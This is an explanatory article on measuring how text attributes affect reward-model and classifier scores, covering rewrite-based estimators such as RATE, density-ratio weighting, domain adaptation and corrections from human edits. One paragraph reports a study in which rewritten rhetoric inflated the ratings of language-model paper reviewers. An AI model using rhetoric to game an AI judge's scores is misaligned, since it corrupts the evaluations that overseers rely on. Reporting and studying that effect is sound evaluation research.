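A null result means that the test could not distinguish the edit from a paraphrase, which is how Yang and colleagues interpret theirs. With only 100 medical texts, they could have missed modest effects.

Kumar measured what such a test would miss by adding a known shift to reworded English and running the analysis again. With about 360 items, the analysis detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, 0.04 in 70%, and 0.02 in 19%. Detecting a shift of 0.02 in 80% of runs would take about 850 items. An evaluator can do the same with neutral rewrites by adding a fixed number of points to the scorer's outputs to learn what size of effect the test would probably have detected.

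The estimate also needs an interval. In Kumar's study, translating items into Spanish lowered the stereotype score by 0.006 more than rewording the English did, a difference that was not significant. The interval ran from −0.009 to 0.021, so the data are compatible with no extra drop, but also with one almost as large as the 0.025 to 0.029 found for Korean, Swahili and Hindi.

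## Rewriting twice so that the rewriter's changes cancel

A neutral paraphrase is a good control only if it tidies a text as much as the attribute edit does, and the evaluator has to make sure of that. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which Reber and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, achieves most of this match automatically. The rewriter switches the attribute and then switches it back, and the evaluator compares the scores of the two rewrites without using the original's score. If the rewriter corrects the spelling of everything it rewrites, both versions are correctly spelt, so spelling can't explain the difference between their scores.

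### The estimate, step by step

Let y be a response whose attribute value is w. The first rewrite, y′ = Re(x, y, 1 − w), has the opposite value. The second rewrite, y″ = Re(x, y′, w), has the original value again. Both estimates subtract the score of a text without the attribute from the score of a text with it:

| Original response | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|
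| Has the attribute (W = 1) | R(x, y) − R(x, y′) | R(x, y″) − R(x, y′) |
| Lacks the attribute (W = 0) | R(x, y′) − R(x, y) | R(x, y′) − R(x, y″) |

The whole algorithm is short.

1. Label every response as having the attribute or lacking it. A classifier can predict missing labels.
2. Rewrite each response to switch the attribute, then rewrite the result to switch it back.
3. Score both rewrites with the original prompt.
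4. Average the double-rewrite estimates over the n₁ responses that had the attribute, which gives the ATT, and over the n₀ responses that lacked it, which gives the ATU.
5. Combine them: ATE = (n₁ × ATT + n₀ × ATU) / (n₁ + n₀).

The misspelt film review that began with a vowel scored −7.6 before rewriting and −5.6 after each rewrite. The single-rewrite estimate was −2.0, but the double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

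To see what happened, write the score of each rewrite as the score of the perfect counterfactual plus an error. Call the error ε₀ for the version without the attribute and ε₁ for the version with it. For a response that has the attribute, the single-rewrite estimate is the true effect minus ε₀, while the double-rewrite estimate is

true effect + ε₁ − ε₀.

Neither error has to be small as long as they are equal on average. In the vowel example, both are about 2 points.

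For this response, ε₁ equals the round-trip change d from the earlier check, because the perfect counterfactual with the attribute is the original. RATE therefore adds d to the single-rewrite estimate for responses that have the attribute and subtracts d for responses that lack it. If d averages zero in both groups, the two methods give the same average estimate.

RATE also handles wrong labels better than the single-rewrite estimate does. The response that called bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup was wrongly labelled as negative. GPT-4o first rewrote it to call the soup "wonderful", then rewrote that version to call it "disappointing". The single-rewrite estimate compares "wonderful" with "great" and is 0.002. The double-rewrite estimate compares "wonderful" with "disappointing", which do differ in sentiment, and is 0.052. The response still counts towards the ATU when it should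 count towards the ATT.

Some judges compare two responses and return a preference rather than a score for each. Reber and colleagues extend the method to these judges by having them compare y′ with y″. If the preference depends only on the difference between two scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the method works the same way as with separate scores. A language-model judge may favour the first or second position, so it makes sense to show it each pair in both orders.

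The second rewrite roughly doubles the cost, but rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice still cost only about $60. This was with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. An evaluator can use the same method with a newer model, but the correction may be larger or smaller than it was for GPT-4o because the newer model may make different off-target changes.

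It is safer to implement the comparison from the algorithm than from the surrounding text. In one version of the paper, the single-rewrite formula reverses the target values, so a response that already has the attribute is rewritten to have it.

### The assumptions and the proof

Reber and colleagues describe a response as Y(W, Z, ξ), where W is the attribute, Z is everything else that rewriting preserves, such as topic and language, and ξ is whatever else rewriting may change, such as grammar, punctuation and word choice.

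The first assumption is that a rewriter sets W as instructed, leaves Z unchanged, and draws a new ξ from its own distribution, which for GPT-4o would be the distribution of GPT-like wording. This distribution must be the same whether the rewriter adds or removes the attribute, and whether the input is a human's text or the rewriter's own output.

The second assumption is additivity. The score must split into two parts,

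R(x, Y(W, Z, ξ)) = A(x, W, Z) + B(x, ξ),

so that good spelling, for example, is worth the same number of points with the attribute as without it. The attribute may still interact with anything in Z. A scorer that likes lists in instructions and dislikes them in conversation can satisfy additivity, because rewriting doesn't turn instructions into conversation.

Let y = Y(1, z, v) be an original response that has the attribute, where v is its spelling, grammar and wording. Let m₁ and m₂ be what the first and second rewrites put in place of v. The proof that RATE is unbiased has five lines.

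1. R(x, y″) − R(x, y′) = R(x, Y(1, z, m₂)) − R(x, Y(0, z, m₁)). By the first assumption, the two rewrites differ only in W and in the rewriter's own choices.
2. This equals A(x, 1, z) + B(x, m₂) − A(x, 0, z) − B(x, m₁), by additivity.
3. Averaged over the rewriter's choices, it is A(x, 1, z) − A(x, 0, z). Since m₁ and m₂ come from the same distribution, B(x, m₁) and B(x, m₂) have the same average and cancel.
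4. Adding and subtracting B(x, v) gives A(x, 1, z) + B(x, v) − A(x, 0, z) − B(x, v).
5. By additivity again, this is R(x, Y(1, z, v)) − R(x, Y(0, z, v)), the true effect for the original response.

Averaging over all responses with the attribute gives the ATT. The same argument with the signs reversed gives the ATU, and the weighted average of the two is the ATE.

The third line of the proof requires a weaker assumption: the rewriter's changes in the two directions can differ, as long as they change the score by the same number of points on average. The fourth and fifth lines require full additivity because they extend the result measured on the rewritten text to the original text, including its typos.

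The estimate is also consistent, meaning it approaches the true value as the number of responses, n, grows. This part of the proof assumes that the scores are bounded, that the responses are independent draws from one population, and that some have the attribute and some lack it. The typical error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many responses. Responses to the same prompt are not independent, so an evaluator who has several per prompt should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole prompts.

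### Three experiments with planted correlations

Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on a commercial-grade reward model, so Reber and colleagues set up tests in which they had good reason to expect a particular answer.

In one test, typos went together with an opening vowel. They print ten of these film reviews with scores from the reward model ArmoRM, which lie between about 0.05 and 0.11. The three that begin with a vowel contain scrambled words such as "aws" for "was", and the excerpts from the other seven do not. Averaging the printed scores gives these estimates of the effect of an opening vowel:

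| Original reviews | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Three that begin with a vowel | −0.0208 | 0.0001 |
| Seven that begin with a consonant | 0.0025 | 0.0017 |

For the misspelt reviews, comparing each original with its rewrite makes an opening vowel appear to lower the score a lot, and rewriting twice removes almost all of this apparent effect. But GPT-4o failed to change the first letter to a consonant in two of the three reviews. It turned "Up until the last 20 minutes" into "Until the last 20 minutes", and the score rose from 0.079 to 0.109. Both versions begin with a vowel, so the whole increase came from tidying, which makes this an unusually clean measurement of an off-target change. For the same two reviews, the double-rewrite estimate compared two texts that both began with a vowel, so it would have been near zero even if the reward model scored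 opening vowels lower. In the third review the switch worked ("Picture being asked" and "Imagine being asked"), and the estimate was −0.001.

The test with length used DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, to score the 11 resampled sets of film reviews described earlier. Reber and colleagues assumed that the true effect was close to zero, because an accurate classifier shouldn't call a review more positive for being longer. As long reviews became more likely to be positive across the sets, the naive comparison gave a large effect of length, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero throughout. Reber and colleagues report 9,374 reviews in each set, but the group sizes they list add up to about 9,148, perhaps because the list leaves out reviews of more than 512 tokens.

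The classifier may respond to length even if the ATE is zero. For example, extra length might make the classifier more certain, raising the score of a positive review by 0.03 and lowering the score of a negative one by 0.03. Half the reviews in every dataset were positive, so the ATE would be zero in all of them. In the last dataset, where every long review is positive and every short one is negative, the ATT would be 0.03 and the ATU −0.03. The ATT and ATU are therefore more informative than their average about whether the classifier responds to length.

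The remaining test estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores. It used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a collection of responses that people rated on a five-point scale for helpfulness, complexity and three other qualities. In the first dataset, helpful and unhelpful responses were equally likely to be complex. By the last, every helpful response was complex and every unhelpful one was simple. The naive estimate rose steadily across the datasets, while the single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant, with the double-rewrite estimate varying less.

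The true effect in the HelpSteer test is unknown, although it should be positive, so the test shows only that RATE is insensitive to the correlation with complexity. The single-rewrite estimate did almost as well, so the test is stronger evidence for rewriting than for rewriting twice. The misspelt reviews are better evidence for the second rewrite, because the rewriter's habits were confounded with the attribute in that test.

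None of these experiments is a strong test of additivity. The first letter of a review should not affect the score whether the spelling is good or bad, so there is almost no effect for the spelling to change.

### When typos change the size of the effect

Let E be the share of words in a text that contain typos, and suppose that the score is

R = tW + bE + gWE.

The number t is the attribute's effect in a text without typos, b is what typos do to a text without the attribute, and g is how much typos change the attribute's effect. Additivity holds only if g is zero. Let v be the share of typos in the original, and m the share that remains after rewriting. For a response that has the attribute:

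- the true effect is (t + bv + gv) − bv = t + gv;
- the single-rewrite estimate is (t + bv + gv) − bm = t + gv + b(v − m);
- the double-rewrite estimate is (t + bm + gm) − bm = t + gm.

RATE removes b completely, however large it is. It also replaces v with m, so it estimates the attribute's effect in a text with as many typos as the rewriter leaves.

Suppose t = 0.5, b = −4 and g = 1. If 30% of the original's words contain typos and the rewriter corrects them all, then v = 0.3 and m = 0. The second row of the table gives the same calculation for a response that lacks the attribute.

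| Original response | True effect | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Lacks the attribute | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The single-rewrite estimate has the wrong sign in one direction and is more than twice the true effect in the other. RATE gives 0.5 in both directions, which is too low for the originals but correct for clean text. If half the responses have the attribute, the single-rewrite estimates average 0.65, which is closer than RATE to the true effect for the originals, but only by luck, because the average falls to 0.44 if 60% have the attribute.

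RATE can also get the sign wrong. With t = −0.1 and everything else as before, the attribute adds 0.2 points to the misspelt originals, but RATE returns −0.1. Since the estimates from both directions agree, the evaluator could not detect the error from the results.

To test for an interaction with spelling, a short program can add typos to 30% of the words in both y′ and y″, and the evaluator can score them again. In the example, the difference rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which reveals the interaction and gives the effect for misspelt text. The same method works for missing line breaks, lower-case letters, and other features that a program can restore without changing anything else, but not for a sarcastic tone or an unusual turn of phrase.

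Otherwise, the evaluator should report a RATE estimate as an effect on text of the kind the named rewriter produces.

### Whether the second rewrite ends up where the first did

The other assumption is that both rewrites have the same distribution of off-target features. This may not hold, because the first rewrite usually starts from a person's text and the second always starts from the rewriter's own output.

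Mao, Vondrick and colleagues (2024) found in *RAIDAR* that language models asked to rewrite a text change human writing more than machine writing, and they built a detector on this tendency. Perrone and Romano (2026) measured it in *ARB* with four open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and 1,800 news articles, stories and web pages written by people. Each model rewrote the human texts and its own texts on the same topics, with very similar instructions for both. The normalised edit distance, which is 0 for identical texts and 1 for completely different ones, was 0.602 for the human texts and 0.348 for the machine texts.

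RATE can still work when the two edit distances differ, because its assumption is about the text each rewrite produces, while edit distance measures how much each rewrite changed. If the first rewrite corrects forty typos and the second has none left to correct, the edits are very unequal, but both versions have perfect spelling, so the effect of spelling cancels. RATE's estimates suffer when the second rewrite takes the rewriter's changes further than the first did.

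Other results from Perrone and Romano suggest that it sometimes does. Although the rewriter had instructions to keep the length about the same, it shortened the human texts from an average of 297 words to 227, and the machine texts from 237 to 210. A rewriter that trims every text by a tenth each time would make y″ consistently shorter than y′, and a scorer that favors longer texts would then give y″ a lower score.

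They also ran detectors of machine-written text, with thresholds set to flag 1% of the human originals. FastDetectGPT flagged 30.8% of the rewritten human texts and 78.3% of the rewritten machine texts, and Binoculars flagged 15.1% and 83.0%. If one rewrite gave every text the same machine-like style, these shares should have been about equal for human and machine texts. Human text therefore seems to keep some of its original style after one rewrite, and a second rewrite could remove more of it.

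This evidence is indirect because the machine texts started from a topic or a summary, so they also differed from the human texts in content. Perrone and Romano don't claim to have isolated the effect of who wrote the source. They also told the models to change the wording and sentence structure where possible. RATE's instruction is to change only the attribute, which should leave less room for drift.

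What happens over many rounds is better documented. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row, each time starting from the previous paraphrase. The texts soon began to alternate between two similar forms, so that each paraphrase resembled the one two steps before it. To measure this, they used

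τ₂ = 1 − the average edit distance between paraphrases two steps apart,

which is 1 for a perfect two-step cycle. It ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B, with GPT-4o at 0.81. Randomly changing the prompt or alternating between four models did not break the cycle. An evaluator therefore can't count on a different model for the second rewrite to bring back the human style.

The first paraphrase was unlike the later ones. Wang, Li and colleagues measured how easily a model could reconstruct each text from its paraphrase. The human original was hard to reconstruct, but later texts quickly became easy, as the models were mostly replacing words with synonyms. The same cycles appeared in four other tasks. The weakest cycle, at 0.65, was in changing the style from informal to formal, the task most like an attribute edit.

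Studies of other kinds of text found similar timing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that when models repeatedly refined abstracts, they made most of the edits in the first few rounds and only small surface changes after that. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote computer code to make it more readable. For code with meaningless names, the first round left only 31% of the lines unchanged, while from the third round on, each type of change affected at most 5%. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes an experiment by Perez and colleagues in which models passed texts along a chain, and the texts' toxicity, positivity and difficulty drifted towards equilibrium values over successive rewrites. Such a drift may not be complete after one rewrite, as RATE would need it to be.

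Edits matter here only if they change scores. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) tracked the ratings that language-model reviewers gave to papers as another model rewrote their rhetoric up to three times. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the rewriter, the overall rating rose by an average of 0.289 after one round and 0.410 after two under the standard setting, and by 0.463 and 0.624 under a stricter one. A third round added little. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the gains after three rounds were only 0.080 under the standard setting and 0.153 under the stricter one. These figures don't apply directly to RATE, because all the rewrites pushed in one direction, whereas RATE reverses its instruction. They do show that a second rewrite can add 35% to 42% as much as the first.

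In the earlier case, the attribute adds 0.3 points and the first round of tidying adds 0.5. With a similar proportion, the second round would add another 0.2, so y″ would have 0.7 points from tidying and y′ would have 0.5.

| Original response | True effect | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Lacks the attribute | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

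RATE is still off by 0.2 points, compared with 0.5 for the single-rewrite estimate, and its error is in the opposite direction. So if the ATT is above the ATU with double rewrites but below it with single rewrites, that is a sign that the rewriter was still tidying the text in the second round.

### A third rewrite as a test

The evidence on repeated rewriting suggests an inexpensive check, which follows from the formulas although Reber and colleagues don't propose it. Switch the attribute once more to get y‴ = Re(x, y″, 1 − w). This version has the same attribute value as y′, and the rewriter produced both. If the first assumption holds,

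R(x, y‴) − R(x, y′)

should average zero. In the example just given, with no further tidying in the third round, it averages 0.2, which is exactly the size of RATE's error.

If the average is clearly different from zero, the evaluator can compare y″ with y‴ instead of with y′, so that both are rewrites of text the rewriter had already written. In the example, this gives 0.3 in both directions. It requires 50% more rewrites, which costs about another $30 for the 25,000 film reviews, and it moves the text even further from what people wrote. Trying it on a few hundred responses first would usually show whether it is worthwhile.

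A third rewrite can't reveal side effects that depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the rewriter adds enthusiasm worth 0.5 points when it makes a review positive and removes it when it makes a review negative. Then y′ and y‴ match perfectly, the ATT and ATU agree, and RATE is 0.5 points too high in both. None of the studies of repeated paraphrasing tests this, because their models performed the same kind of rewrite in every round or deliberately cycled between two styles. The evaluator has to compare y′ and y″ side by side, preferably with a count of exclamation marks, intensifiers and anything else that seems to change with the attribute, and then add those features to the list of things the instruction holds fixed.

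### Attributes that the rewriter can't restore

RATE also needs the second rewrite to restore the attribute. This is usually easy for sentiment, since the rewriter only has to replace "terrible" with "wonderful". But a response is often helpful because of the information it contains, and if the first rewrite deletes that information, the second can't recover it from the text.

One helpful response in HelpSteer summarised a conversation about treatments for anxiety. When asked to make it less helpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking." When asked to make this more helpful, it offered to help and asked what the user wanted to know about pills. The original scored 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040. The single-rewrite estimate is therefore 0.117. RATE's double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites, both of them useless answers, and is −0.007, as if helpfulness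 slightly lowered the score.

The same thing happened with other responses. Reber and colleagues print eight from this experiment, seven of which were originally helpful. For those seven, the single-rewrite estimates average 0.038 and the double-rewrite estimates almost exactly zero. Seven responses are far too few to estimate an effect, and the single-rewrite figure includes any other damage GPT-4o did when it made the answers worse. But the gap comes largely from responses like the one about anxiety. In another, GPT-4o turned a summary of a dispute about changing the clocks into a polite note thanking the user for sharing their thoughts.

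The rewriter can also overshoot. The one response that began as unhelpful was about VVMs, which it credited with protecting over a billion people from infectious diseases. GPT-4o's more helpful version barely changed the score, from 0.077 to 0.080. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to be less helpful, leaving a single sentence saying that VVMs have been around since 1996, and the score fell to 0.045. The double-rewrite estimate of 0.035 is about twelve times the single-rewrite estimate of 0.003, because the second rewrite was much less helpful than the original. Instructions such as "more helpful" and "shorter" specify the direction of a change but not how far to go, so RATE measures the difference in score between what the rewriter produces as helpful text and what it produces as unhelpful text.

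Material that the rewriter adds causes less trouble. One HelpSteer response consisted of the single word "Drama". GPT-4o was asked to make it more complex and wrote a passage on drama's "myriad forms". When asked to simplify that passage, it wrote another on drama's "various forms". Comparing the one-word original with the first rewrite mixes complexity with length. Both rewrites are full passages, so most of the added length cancels when they are compared with each other.

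The earlier check for the attribute's presence should therefore cover y″ as well as y′. If the attribute comes back in only some of the texts, the evaluator can show the rewriter the prompt, so that it has the question the response should answer. Reber and colleagues did not do this. Showing it the original response as well would restore the information, but also the typos and wording, and RATE works only because both rewrites have lost those. For an attribute made of facts, RATE is therefore better suited to responses that initially lack the attribute, because the first rewrite adds the information and the second only has to remove it.

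## Using original texts and human edits to correct the estimate

Rewriting twice compares two tidy texts, so it measures the attribute's effect on tidy text. If the effect differs in text as people type it, more rewriting won't help, because every rewrite is tidy. The evaluator needs information that doesn't come from the rewriter. Some can come from the original texts and from people editing a few of them by hand.

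### Giving more weight to rewrites that resemble originals

Some rewrites stay closer to the originals than others. Suppose 20% of the double rewrites still contain typos, and the attribute adds 0.8 points to the score of a rewrite with typos and 0.5 points to the score of a clean one. The plain average over the rewrites is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56. But if 70% of the originals contain typos, the average effect on the originals is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. The evaluator can recover this number from the rewrites by giving each one with typos a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 and each clean one a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

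These weights are *density ratios*. Each one is the probability of a text in the population of interest divided by its probability in the population that the evaluator has. In *Text-Transport*, Lin and colleagues use them to carry results from one body of text to another. They have texts from a source distribution P_R, along with readers' responses, and want the average response to texts from a target distribution P_T. If Yᵢ is the response to text xᵢ, the estimate is

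μ̂ = (1/n) Σ [P_T(xᵢ) / P_R(xᵢ)] × Yᵢ.

A text x appears in the source with probability P_R(x), so weighting it by the ratio P_T(x)/P_R(x) leaves P_T(x). The estimate is therefore unbiased if the ratios are correct. The natural effect in the target is the estimate for texts with the attribute minus the estimate for texts without it.

Lin and colleagues don't apply this algebra to rewrites, but it also works with the rewrites as the source and the originals as the target. The evaluator should weight the double-rewrite differences, not just the scores, because the scorer can already score the originals. The weight for each difference depends on how much the second rewrite, y″, resembles an original with the same attribute value.

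Nobody knows the probability of a whole text, so Lin and colleagues estimate the ratio in two ways. One is to train a classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart. By Bayes' rule,

P_T(x) / P_R(x) = [P(T | x) / P(R | x)] × [P(R) / P(T)],

where P(T | x) is the classifier's probability that x came from the target, and P(T) is the target's share of the training texts. With equal numbers of each, the last factor is 1, and a rewrite that the classifier rates 80% likely to be an original gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Their classifier was a logistic regression on embeddings. They trained it on a tenth of the texts and used the remaining source texts for the estimate. They also divided every weight by the average weight, which keeps the estimate stable. (The paper's version of the formula turns the last factor upside down, but this division cancels it.)

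The other way is to get the probabilities directly from a language model. Lin and colleagues prompted GPT-3 as if it were writing each kind of text, for example with "You are writing a positive statement", and divided a text's probability under one prompt by its probability under the other. This requires no training and no texts from the target.

### How well the weights worked

Lin and colleagues tested both versions on three datasets with known responses in the source and the target. The first used Amazon reviews of musical instruments as the source and of office supplies as the target, with simulated votes for helpfulness. The second, EmoBank, has sentences that people rated for positivity. Its source sentences were mostly positive and its target sentences mostly negative. The third had comments that people had labelled as hate speech or not. Its source was Reddit and its target was Gab,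 which some users join after other platforms block them.

The baseline was a model trained on the source texts to predict responses, then applied to the target texts. The table shows the error in the estimated average response as a fraction of the standard deviation of the target responses.

| Method | Amazon | EmoBank | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.073 | 0.903 | 0.351 |
| Weights from a classifier | 0.019 | 0.832 | 0.257 |
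| Weights from GPT-3 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.943 |

The classifier's weights beat the baseline every time, but the Amazon result is a best case because Lin and colleagues had assigned those reviews to the source or the target using known probabilities, and they used those probabilities in the formula instead of estimates from a trained classifier. On EmoBank, the improvement was small and the estimate still differed significantly from the true average.

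On hate speech, GPT-3's weights had nearly three times the baseline's error. Lin and colleagues point out that the estimate was very close to the truth and that the large error reflects its wide confidence interval, whereas the baseline had hardly moved from the source towards the target. That is a fair defence of the method in principle, but an evaluator with one dataset gets only one estimate, and with such a wide interval it could be far from the truth.

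They attribute the instability to the tiny probability of any particular text, since dividing one tiny number by another magnifies small errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because across the middle half of the source texts the ratio varied by a factor of about 190 for hate speech but about 36,000 for Amazon, where the error was small. Still, anyone who uses a language model's probabilities should check the spread of the weights before looking at the estimate.

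Another useful check is to read the texts with the largest weights. In EmoBank's mostly positive source, the classifier gave some of its largest weights to headlines such as "7 Die As US Helicopter Crashes in Iraq", which belongs with negative sentences. GPT-3 gave its largest weights to sentences such as "Where is the authority?", whose resemblance to negative sentences is harder to see.

### When a few texts carry most of the weight

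Very unequal weights waste most of the data. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted texts that would give an equally precise average. Suppose 10 of 1,000 rewrites have a weight of 50 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.5. The weights add up to 500 + 495 = 995, and their squares to 25,000 + 247.5 = 25,247.5. The effective sample size is 995² / 25,247.5, or about 39. The margin of error is about five times what it would be with 1,000 equal weights, and half of the estimate depends on ten texts.

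A very accurate classifier produces weights like these. It gives almost every rewrite a near-zero probability of being an original, and therefore a near-zero weight, so the few it misclassifies as originals receive nearly all the weight. If it never makes a mistake, there is nothing to reweight, because the rewriter produces no texts like the originals. Lin and colleagues require that any text that could occur in the target also be possible in the source. They doubt, for example, that effects could be carried over from technical manuals to Shakespearean poetry.

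Rewrites often come close to failing this requirement. The GPT-2 classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained to tell paraphrases from originals had an AUC of 99.0%. A weaker classifier would give more even weights, but only because it misses some of the differences, which the weights then can't correct for.

A practical compromise is to compute the weights from only a few features that the scorer responds to, such as typos, length and line breaks. In the example with typos, the weights of 3.5 and 0.375 leave an effective sample size of 390 out of 1,000. The result estimates the effect on text that has typos as often as the originals but otherwise resembles the rewrites, and the evaluator should say so when reporting it.

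### Predicting outcomes for text that nobody has read

*Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2024) deals with a harder problem, for example estimating whether a social-media post would get a different reaction if it were angrier. A language model can write the angrier post, but nobody has reacted to it, so its outcome has to be predicted from the outcomes of published posts.

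An ordinary prediction model may do badly here because it has learned only from unedited posts. Guo and colleagues use *domain adaptation*, a family of methods for making a model work on a kind of text for which it has no labelled examples. Their model has three parts. An encoder, BERT, turns each text into a vector. One small classifier predicts the outcome from the vector, and another predicts whether the text is an original or a transformed one. Training minimises

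L = L_outcome − λ L_domain,

where L_outcome and L_domain are the errors of the two classifiers and λ sets the balance between them. The second classifier tries to tell the two kinds of text apart while the encoder is trained, through the minus sign, to make this difficult. If it succeeds, what the model learned about outcomes from originals should also hold for the transformed texts. The estimated effect is the average predicted outcome for the transformed texts minus the average predicted outcome for the originals.

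They tested the method in three settings, using simulated outcomes so that the true effect was known. In the first, they estimated whether positive product reviews attract more clicks. The other two used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model judged the posts. One setting tested whether it blamed the poster more often after seeing the top-ranked comment, and the other tested whether it did so after Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made the post angrier. The table gives the average error in the estimated effect over five runs.

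| Method | Reviews | Comments | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction (BERT) | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Prediction with domain adaptation | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Weighting | 27.29 | 3.43 | 154.61 |
| Weighting and ordinary prediction combined | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Domain adaptation did best, but its advantage over ordinary prediction was small compared with the variation between runs. For anger, its error was 0.05 ± 0.03, compared with 0.09 ± 0.07 for ordinary prediction.

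The errors from weighting are too large for the estimates to be useful. Every outcome was 0 or 1, so no true effect can be larger than 1, yet one estimate was wrong by 154.61. Guo and colleagues explain that the classifier used to compute the weights gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for reviews and anger. It could easily separate the groups because they differed in the attribute itself, with positive reviews in one group and negative reviews in the other, or furious posts in one and calmer posts in the other. This is a good reason to compare originals only with rewrites that have the same attribute value. Guo and colleagues also didn't divide the weights by their average. Doing so would have kept the weighted mean between 0 and 1, although it would still have depended on very few texts.

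An evaluator who can run the scorer on any text doesn't need to predict its scores, since the real ones are easy to get. Domain adaptation is for outcomes that can't be obtained on demand, such as clicks, votes, or the decisions a model made, now available only in a log, before its developer withdrew it.

Even then, the method corrects the prediction, not the rewrite. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that making a post angrier may also make it more toxic, in which case the estimate includes the effect of toxicity. To limit the rewriter's influence, they had Claude rephrase the original posts at the same level of anger and used these as the comparison group, much like a neutral rewrite. The prediction model in that experiment therefore learned only from machine-written posts, so the result doesn't show how well the method handles the difference between human and machine text. Anger is also the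 clearest difference between the two groups, so training pushes the encoder to discard information about anger, whose effect the evaluator wants to measure.

### What human edits showed about model-written ones

A person can change one thing in a review and leave the typos alone, so human edits give the most direct evidence about the original distribution. CEBaB, a collection of edited restaurant reviews, is the most thorough example. Abraham and D'Oosterlinck started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. They asked crowd workers to change what a review implied about the food, service, ambiance or noise, making it positive, negative or absent, and to hold everything else constant. This produced 15,089 texts in total. Five other people checked each aspect of each text, and five more rated the whole review from one to five stars.

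For 99% of the edits, most of the workers who checked the aspect agreed that it had the intended value. The share of the text that changed clustered around 0.28 and 0.77, so changing a single aspect sometimes required extensive rewriting. Human editors also make off-target changes, so the evaluator should explicitly tell them not to change spelling or formatting.

People also rated the edited reviews in the collection, so a scorer's response to an edit can be compared with theirs. Changing bad service to good service raised the human rating by 0.98 stars on average, but it raised a BERT classifier's rating by 1.42. For food, the increases were much closer, at 1.84 stars for people and 1.90 for the classifier.

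Gat and colleagues used the human edits to judge other ways of getting a counterfactual. They computed the change in a classifier's output from the original review to the human edit, and from the original review to a substitute, then measured the distance between the two changes. They repeated this for 24 kinds of edit and five classifiers. The table gives the average distance, where zero would mean that the substitute always had the same effect as the human edit.

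| Substitute for the human edit | One substitute | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Edit by T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Edit by ChatGPT, shown no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Another original review, matched by a specially trained model | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Another original review with the right aspect labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
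| Another original review, chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Model-written edits were much better substitutes than other people's reviews. Averaging over several rewrites of the same text helped further, and a small model trained on human edits did better than ChatGPT. An evaluator who already has a few thousand human edits might therefore benefit from training a rewriter on them.

But it is hard to say how much of the 0.3 distance comes from the rewriter. Two people asked to praise the service in the same review would also write different sentences, and the comparison has no second human edit to measure that variation. Distances also have no sign, so errors in opposite directions add up here, although they would cancel in the average treatment effect. The evaluator needs the signed gap to correct an average.

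Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, question whether human edits should be the standard. The person editing a CEBaB restaurant review did not eat the meal, so the edit is only a guess at what the reviewer would have written. CEBaB's reviews are also short and simple, so it is unclear how well model-written edits would do on longer texts.

Their alternative is to generate the texts from a process they control. They write down which concepts influence which others, then have a language model write a text from the concepts' values, a template and an invented author. For the counterfactual, they change one concept, update the concepts that depend on it, and have the model write again from the same template and author, with its randomness switched off. This makes the pair exact by construction. The effect includes the changes in the dependent concepts, so it is not the isolated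 effect of the concept they changed.

Benchmarks of this kind are useful for testing whether an estimator such as RATE recovers a known answer. They can't correct an estimate for human-written text, because no person wrote any of their texts. For this reason, Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals silver rather than gold.

### Correcting many rewrites with a few human edits

Human editing is too expensive for thousands of texts, but a few hundred human edits are enough to measure how wrong the rewriter's estimate is. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives a statistical method for a similar situation, in which a researcher has a machine's predictions for a large dataset and trustworthy labels for a small one. Treating the predictions as true gives a precise but possibly wrong answer. The method uses the small dataset to estimate the error and subtracts it from the answer.

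For rewrites, let Sᵢ be the effect for text i according to the rewriter, and Hᵢ the effect according to a human edit, meaning the difference in score between the original and the edited version. The evaluator has Sᵢ for N texts. For a further n texts, drawn at random from the same collection, the evaluator has both. The corrected estimate is

(mean of S over the N texts) + (mean of H − S over the n texts).

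Suppose the average effect is 0.90 on 5,000 texts with the rewriter's edits. On another 200 texts, the average effect is 0.60 with human edits and 0.95 with the rewriter's. The difference is 0.60 − 0.95 = −0.35, so the corrected estimate is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55.

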